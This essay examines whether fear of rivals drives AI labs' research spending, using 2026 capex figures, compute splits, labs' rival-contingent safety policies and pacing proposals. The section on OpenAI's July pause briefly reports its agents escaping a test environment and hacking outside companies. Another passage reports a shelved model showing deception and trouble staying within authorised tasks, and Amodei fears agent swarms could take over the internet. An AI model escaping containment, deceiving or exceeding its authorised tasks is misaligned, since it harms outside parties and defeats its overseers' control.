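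Cockburn and Henderson also found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals were getting good results. They think knowledge was spreading between firms, so a rival's progress partly helped other firms. In a pure winner-takes-all race, a rival's success should leave less for everyone else to discover.

These results count against simple tit-for-tat spending, in which each firm raises its budget because another has. They don't show that the firms ignored each other, and Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge that many kinds of behaviour fit strategic competition. In the simple contest, for example, a small increase by an equal rival hardly changes a lab's best response, so the two budgets would look unrelated even though competition had set both.

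Drug discovery also differs from the AI race that people fear. A large drug company runs many programmes at once, so it still has the others if a rival patents one drug first. If a single capability could decide which AI lab survives, a lab would have much more reason to watch its rivals' spending and respond to it.

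## Checking the argument against what AI companies spend

AI companies' budgets pose the same puzzle as the drug companies' did. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, all spend far more than they did two years ago. Each may fear the others, or they may all see the same customers waiting. Rising totals fit both explanations, but the two differ on some points that we can check:

| | If fear of a rival drives spending | If demand drives spending |
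|---|---|---|
| A rival makes a breakthrough | Plans jump soon afterwards | Plans change only if the news changes expected sales |
| Spending compared with expected sales | More than sales could justify | Rises and falls with orders |
| Limits of money, chips and power | Companies spend up to them | Companies reach them only if customers want more than they can supply |
| Use of computing power | Shifts towards research as a rival gets close | Shifts towards serving customers as sales grow |

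None of these tests fully isolates the fear of falling behind, because a rival's breakthrough often reveals demand too. Google learned from ChatGPT that OpenAI had got ahead, but also that millions of people would use a chatbot.

### Capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, pays for things a company will use for years, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. The four companies spent about $410 billion on it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion. The table shows Fitzgerald's figures beside the free cash flow that 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports for each company. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending.

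| Company | 2026 plan at the start of the year | 2026 plan in October | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | at least $140bn (estimate) | $170bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |

Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). AI doesn't account for all of the third-quarter shortfall, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine. Meta's capital spending that quarter was 54% of its revenue, compared with 40% at Alphabet.

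### How much of it goes to research

These sums don't measure how much each company spends on research. Google's data centres run search, video and other companies' software as well as its own AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use, so Amazon's or Microsoft's capital spending can pay for hardware that another company uses for research. Epoch AI also points out that much of the world's AI computing power still goes to users other than the top labs.

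A lab's own bill for computing power, or compute, is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. But these bills include the cost of running models for customers, which the field calls inference. Here are the best available estimates of how the two labs divide their compute:

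| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4bn | $1.8bn |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9bn | under a third |

The last row comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The other rows come from Epoch AI, which relied largely on press reports and, for its Anthropic figures, on projections from late 2025.

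OpenAI's research share fell from about 70% to about half even though Google and Anthropic were catching up with it, which looks more like a response to demand than to fear. But OpenAI's total compute grew so fast that its research compute still roughly tripled, by a rough calculation from Epoch's estimates. Anthropic's research share seems to have risen even as its sales grew rapidly. That fits the argument better, but Anthropic was overtaking its rivals at the time, so fear of falling behind may not explain the rise.

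Research spending can also rise for a reason that involves neither rivals nor customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI tools double a lab's effective research labour, an extra chip adds about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as much progress as before. The lab then has a reason to buy more chips until it has doubled its research compute as well. A lab with no competitors would have the same reason. So even without a race, one would expect research spending to rise steeply just as labs begin to automate their research.

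Anthropic estimated that safety work took only about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### Spending after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". If fear alone made companies spend more, Google's 2023 budget should have shown a clear increase. But its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2023 that capital spending that year would be roughly level with the year before. It spent $32.3 billion in 2023, compared with $31.5 billion in 2022.

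Meta, by contrast, spent less than it had planned. Three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it planned to spend $34 billion to $37 billion in 2023. In February it cut that to $30 billion to $33 billion, and it ended up spending about $28 billion. Microsoft quickly made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but it was backing the company that had made the breakthrough.

The four companies' capital spending surged a year later, from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to about $250 billion in 2024. Fear of falling behind may have caused this rise after a delay, since nobody can build a data centre in a few months and AI chips were scarce in 2023. Companies could also respond by shifting money to AI without spending more in total. Meta explained its cut partly by a switch to a new data centre design that could handle AI work, so its budget may have moved towards AI while it shrank.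 But by 2024 the companies had also had a year to see what customers would pay for, so demand may also explain the rise.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought cheap AI would need fewer chips.

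The big spenders didn't cut back. Microsoft kept to the $80 billion it had announced on 3 January for its financial year. Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 on 24 January. Alphabet announced $75 billion on 4 February, when analysts had expected about $58 billion, and Amazon announced about $100 billion two days later.

Alphabet's figure is the most suggestive of a reaction to R1, but companies take months to prepare budgets this large, so much of the spending was probably planned before R1 appeared. R1 also gave the companies conflicting reasons to revise their plans. A rival was closer than they had thought, which the argument treats as a reason to spend more, but that rival seemed to have spent little, which is a reason to spend less. The total rose from about $320 billion in these first announcements to $410 billion by the end of the year, but most of the increases came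 months after R1, as cloud sales grew.

Over the longer run, spending has risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that the largest data centre companies had quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. A series of panics would have made the rise more uneven, although an annual trend can hide many short-term swings.

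### A rival pulls ahead in 2026

The clearest sudden advance of 2026 came on 7 April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines. Alphabet raised its spending plan twice between February and July, first to $180–190 billion and then to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion before the second increase, according to S&P Global (2026).

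But the year's biggest surprise came before Mythos. In February, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion when analysts expected less than $120 billion, as IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) reports. The forecast was about twice Alphabet's 2025 spending. Google was at the front then, as its Gemini 3 Pro had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index three months earlier. Alphabet exceeded analysts' expectations by some $60 billion in that position, and added $20 billion after a rival jumped ahead.

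The later increase is also hard to read as a response to Anthropic, because Anthropic was a customer of Amazon and Google. By September 2026 it had secured at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity for the coming years, including 11 from those two companies, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Some of the extra data centres that Amazon and Google planned after Mythos would therefore serve Anthropic.

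OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument better. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter to $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's grew by 18% to about $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. It was the first time Anthropic's revenue had exceeded OpenAI's. In August, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. It raised its forecast by 13% just after a rival overtook it and while its own sales were growing slowly, which looks like fear of falling behind. But it may also expect chips to cost more or its sales to recover, and it can still change the forecast.

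### Whether sales justify the spending

Demand has grown fast. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. In the third quarter, sales rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Google's cloud business had $514 billion of unfilled orders in the second quarter, up from $460 billion in the first, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*.

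Part of that demand comes from the labs, though. When Anthropic orders chips from Google, it can pay for them only if customers buy enough of its AI or investors keep lending and investing. An AI boom driven by fear could therefore look like healthy demand to Google.

Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Its sales therefore more than covered its compute, including the compute used for research. Anthropic still had a net loss of $23.3 billion that quarter. Since revenue was $17 billion and compute cost about $10 billion, most of the loss must have come from something other than compute, although Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes it largely to computing costs.

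The spending commitments are riskier than current spending. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion by the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year through 2030, compared with revenue now running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic said in its filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet these obligations, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term contracts. Its revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year, so reaching $105 billion is plausible, but it would have a serious problem if growth stopped.

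So the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic spends more than its expected sales justify. Meta is more likely to support the argument, because it has no cloud business whose customers could fill its data centres. So far its AI has paid off mainly by improving its advertising. Meta is spending more than half its revenue in the expectation that its Muse models, which it says are expensive to run, will become profitable once sales reach a large scale.

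### The reasons executives give

Executives give different reasons for spending, which correspond to different quantities in the simple contest. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He explained that Google could find other uses for any infrastructure it didn't need for AI. This reason concerns c, the cost of investing, because a company that can reuse surplus data centres loses less money by building too many.

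Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talks about the prize, V. In October 2026 he called the spending a response to "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said he expected Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google in that round of results. This is weak evidence, since executives talking to shareholders have good reason to focus on revenue.

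Only Zuckerberg clearly talks about L, the loss from losing. He told Bloomberg in July 2024 that many companies might be building too much, but he thought they were being rational, because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. He made the same comparison later, when he talked about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. Zuckerberg also controls Meta, so he can act on this fear when shareholders object. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, and that the company said it would "continue investing aggressively".

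A lab can also lose the race by spending so much that it goes bankrupt. Amodei described this danger in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic could not buy compute as if its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. If it bought enough for revenue of a trillion dollars and took in $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt.

Anthropic has since bought compute on a scale that seems at odds with the warning. In December 2025 it had told investors it would spend $180 billion on servers before 2029. Over the eleven months to September 2026, it signed deals worth up to $517 billion, spread over about a decade. 龙 attributes this to a surge in demand for two of its products, Claude Code and Cowork. If so, Anthropic held back while it was unsure of its sales, even though its rivals were just as threatening then, and spent freely once customers arrived.

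### Companies that hold back or supply their rivals

Not every rich company has joined the race. Apple's capital spending was about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, a small fraction of what its peers spent, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Tesla cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion. Supporters of the argument can say it doesn't apply to either company, since neither is trying to lead in general-purpose AI. But Apple could afford to compete, and a company that can buy a rival's model has less to lose by not building its own.

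Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's frontier lab, SpaceXAI, had the least computing power of the top five labs at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's deal is worth $1.25 billion a month and runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

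A lab that believed second place meant ruin would hardly rent its rivals the chips they could use to beat it. SpaceX may have concluded that it can't catch up for now, which would be a real example of the discouragement effect. It may also plan to use the rent to build more data centres, then take its chips back when it has better models to train on them.

Alphabet sells computing power to its rival Anthropic and also owns part of it. Alphabet reported a profit of $112 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and 69% came from unrealised gains on its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). If Anthropic wins the race, Google's own models may lose customers, but Alphabet's stake will be worth more. This makes Alphabet's L smaller than it would be against a rival it didn't own part of.

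### The limits of money and supply

AI companies can still raise more money, even though negative cash flow suggests that they are spending up to their limits. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. She reports that Alphabet's capital spending may reach $300 billion in 2027. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities in October and was creating a new class of shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Microsoft still has positive cash flow. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to stop labs from getting more compute in the near future.

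Investors could change that. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its October results, and S&P Global Ratings expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, so the limit on a company's budget depends on investors' opinion of the race.

Supply is the tighter limit at the moment. Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Alphabet has been renting capacity from other cloud companies at higher cost because it can't get enough of its own. Intel reported shortages of memory, packaging and other components, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Labs also need sites, grid connections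 and permits for data centres, and local governments have resisted some projects.

AI companies that take every chip they can get could be driven by fear of falling behind, but they could also simply have more customers than they can serve. Epoch's researchers estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If demand slackened and companies went on buying every available chip while leaving half their computing capacity unused, that would be strong evidence of fear.

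### What "maximum" means

Even a lab that buys all the compute it can get has to decide how to use it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. One commenter there guesses that Mythos and Fable were trained with more.

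For Anthropic, 10^26 operations is not much computation. Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. If "maximum investment" means the largest training run a lab could run, Anthropic has mostly stayed far below it.

But that is a poor definition, because a lab could be doing as much research as it can while its training runs stay small. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest figure, and labs find better algorithms by running experiments. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took only a small share of research compute at all three. Labs at the frontier have to try many ideas to find the few that work. A better model also doesn't always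 need a bigger first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

Maximum investment could instead mean putting every available chip into research. No leading lab does this either, since each uses a large share of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its research compute in 2025 by switching off ChatGPT, but it would have lost the revenue, and probably the investors, that pay for next year's chips. Such a move would make sense only for a lab that expected the race to end within months. A lab that expects the race to last years can do more research in total by selling its models now, so the share of compute that labs still use to serve customers is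 some evidence that they don't expect the race to end that soon.

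## Checking the argument against decisions to slow down or press on

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model while spending heavily on research. If the argument from fear is right, such delays will get rarer as automated AI research comes closer, at least while rivals are level. Some labs' safety policies set out in advance what the lab will do if a rival goes ahead, so they are a good place to start checking this.

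### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies, explains that one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. Even the 2025 promise had an exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

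Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and made rivals central to it. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

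An appendix ties Anthropic's commitments to what its competitors do. The two commitments that could require a delay concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

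| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as well as they do |
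| Anything else | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

This is close to a best response written down in advance, since what Anthropic does depends on what it expects others to do. In the first row, Anthropic behaves like a leader that can pause because it will probably win anyway. In the second, it behaves like a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if the others do. The argument from fear applies in the last row, where a rival is close and Anthropic can't be sure the rival is careful.

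Uncertainty makes that last row more likely to apply to Anthropic. It can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it will rarely have clear evidence that none of them is close, and a single secretive lab is enough to rule out the second row. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgment. Secrecy here releases a lab from its promise to wait, rather than making racing more attractive as it does in the cascade of suspicion.

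The rules may soon matter in practice. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling, and the estimate's confidence interval includes 2.

Anthropic may still go ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, but a further rule then requires it to publish what it knows about its competitors, explain how that affected its decision, and get approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The reasoning about rivals resembles Tan's model, in which a danger that exists either way doesn't affect the decision.

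OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar clauses in 2025, though they may have changed them since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer, saying only that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

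If every lab followed OpenAI's 2025 rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. One lab without the rule could start a decline, but the others would have to stop just above that lab's level. So a clause that lets labs relax their safeguards need not lead to a race to the bottom, provided that labs can tell how protective their rivals' safeguards really are.

These clauses show that labs expect a rival's progress to weaken their caution, which is part of the argument. But none of them sets a research budget, so a lab could follow all of them while spending up to its cap or well below it.

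### From Davos to the White House Accord

Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. A month later, Anthropic's new policy made much the same condition a written rule. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. That month, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). The labs did not choose that slowdown, so it isn't evidence about how much they fear falling behind.

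OpenAI's pause in July is better evidence. On 21 July, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A leading lab therefore stopped training while its rivals were close, which is inconsistent with a strict version of the argument. But OpenAI had just lost control of its systems, and a company can still believe the race matters while fearing another breach more than the loss of a few weeks.

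The employees' petition from the same month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, because the world lacks them. It doesn't ask any company to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories know their companies well, so their account of the pressure deserves weight. But their account is weaker evidence that a lab can't slow down alone, since people who want the government to act have a reason to stress that companies can't.

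Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
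2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. This is presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

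Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. He also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, as an opponent. The supporters' statements bound nobody, but even non-binding statements can help if the labs face a trust dilemma.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue a few months earlier, so we would expect OpenAI to have rushed the release if the argument were right. But a model that deceives its users is also a poor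 product, so ordinary quality control could explain the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI also pressed on with automating research. In September it announced that it had built the "automated research intern" it had been aiming for, and it kept its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target doesn't strictly contradict Altman's support for pacing, because a lab can set a date and then delay if safety work falls behind. But it publicly commits OpenAI to building the capability that the petition's signatories worry about.

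On 29 September, leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that it called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House announced in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors don't slow development, though they could make it easier to check a later agreement on speed.

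### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic announced the most deliberate slowdown of the year on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which Amodei says he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, as *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also reports.

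Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Some headlines merged the two decisions, but they affect the race differently. Delaying a training run delays the next model, whereas even a lab racing as hard as it could might pause releases to keep its best model for its own research and prevent distillation, if it could do without the sales.

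The third measure restricts that internal use. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

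Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work for an indefinite period. More than 100 others were to follow, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The transfers may matter more than the six weeks, because they slow work on capabilities while speeding up work on safety.

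Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Investors seem to have been untroubled, as Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If investors had thought that a few weeks' delay could make Anthropic lose the race, the price should have fallen. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and they may also have raised the price.

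Anthropic could also afford the delay. Its stock market listing eleven days earlier had raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). So its budget cap rose sharply in the same month it postponed a training run.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replies that if Anthropic's public claim were false, someone inside would probably expose it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question, if they are free to publish what they find.

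Rivals have had only a few days to respond. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimates that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground by waiting, and it was following a rule much like the one in its policy.

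### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. The forecasters apply a measure in their model of automated AI research, which gives a wide range of results, and take the median delay in reaching certain milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would delay them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

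The effect is so small because the six-week delay holds up only one input to progress. While Anthropic waits to pretrain one model, its staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms and improving later stages of training.

A wait before each new model joins the research has a larger effect, because it recurs with every model. The forecasts below assume that labs keep to such waits throughout the acceleration. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), who ran the same group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

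| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

If superintelligence were six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock get a total delay of less than half that, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. They point out that none of these delays comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

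These are forecasts from one model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. Lifland calls the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain and says they generously assume a start in January 2027 and a wait for every incremental improvement. The reason the training delay has a small effect is more robust than the exact figure. A lab that postpones one training run and continues the rest of its research can't lose the full six weeks unless all its other work depended on that run.

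A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a rival's arrival is random and that a lab has an even chance of finishing first. If the rival's mean arrival time is 12 months away, slipping by two and a half days lowers the lab's chance from 50% to 49.7%, while slipping by six weeks lowers it to 44.6%. If the mean is 3 months, the figures are 48.6% and 31.6%. On the forecasters' estimate, a lab could be very afraid of losing and still accept the delay for a modest gain in safety. If the delay set its research back six weeks, accepting it would be hard to reconcile with that fear.

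The delay could improve safety even if it hardly slows AI progress. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure and align one model before training it, which is useful no matter when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which fits its effect on Anthropic's products better than its effect on the race to automate research.

### Whether slowing down protects the leader

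Some critics suspect that the leading lab wants to slow the race because it is winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for pacing. He accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous and that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doesn't think a company with so much to gain should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who can influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties.

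The effect of pacing on the leader depends on the rule. If every lab has to halve its speed, a follower that needed three months to reach the leader's present position needs six, so the leader can sell the better product for longer. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier helps followers instead, because only the lab in front has to wait and the others can use the time to catch up. Rules that are expensive to comply with would protect all established labs against newcomers.

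The other leaders' responses fit this mixed picture. Altman supported pacing although his company had just lost its lead in revenue, and Musk supported it although SpaceX's lab has the least computing power of the top five. They would have had good reason to object if they thought pacing would only lock in Anthropic's advantage. But they may have wanted time to catch up, or protection from smaller rivals, and they gave up nothing by agreeing.

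Amodei says that a leading lab that cares about safety gets other labs to improve. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues from this admission that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this influence a weak reason to be in front, since Amodei says that a lab that isn't leading can also have it to some extent.

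### Racing, pacing or too early to tell

Labs sometimes give up speed while a rival is close, so a strict version of the argument, that they never do, is false. OpenAI stopped training after its agents broke out, and it withheld a model that failed its tests. Anthropic postponed a training run even though no incident had forced it to. But the argument is about research investment, and neither a later run nor a two-week wait limits how much a lab spends. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on how much computing power labs may use for AI research. If a lab adopted such a limit by itself, well below what it could afford, that would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

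The delays may also be too short to test the argument. They lasted weeks, and the one that labs could most easily present as a sacrifice may have set dangerous capabilities back by days. A lab that fully believed the argument could still take a precaution that delayed it so little, and could even gain if the precaution impressed regulators, kept anxious staff from leaving or stopped a rival from stealing its model.

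Steps that give up little can still be useful, though. Someone in a trust dilemma would sensibly start with a small step, watch what the others did and take a larger one if they followed. Anthropic's rules, outside evaluators and 14-day experiment all suit that strategy, as does Amodei's refusal to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains the refusal with a guess that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does, in which case stopping alone makes the world less safe. This is Tan's "saviour premium". Even Lifland, who wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, would resume it if China seemed determined to race, though only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

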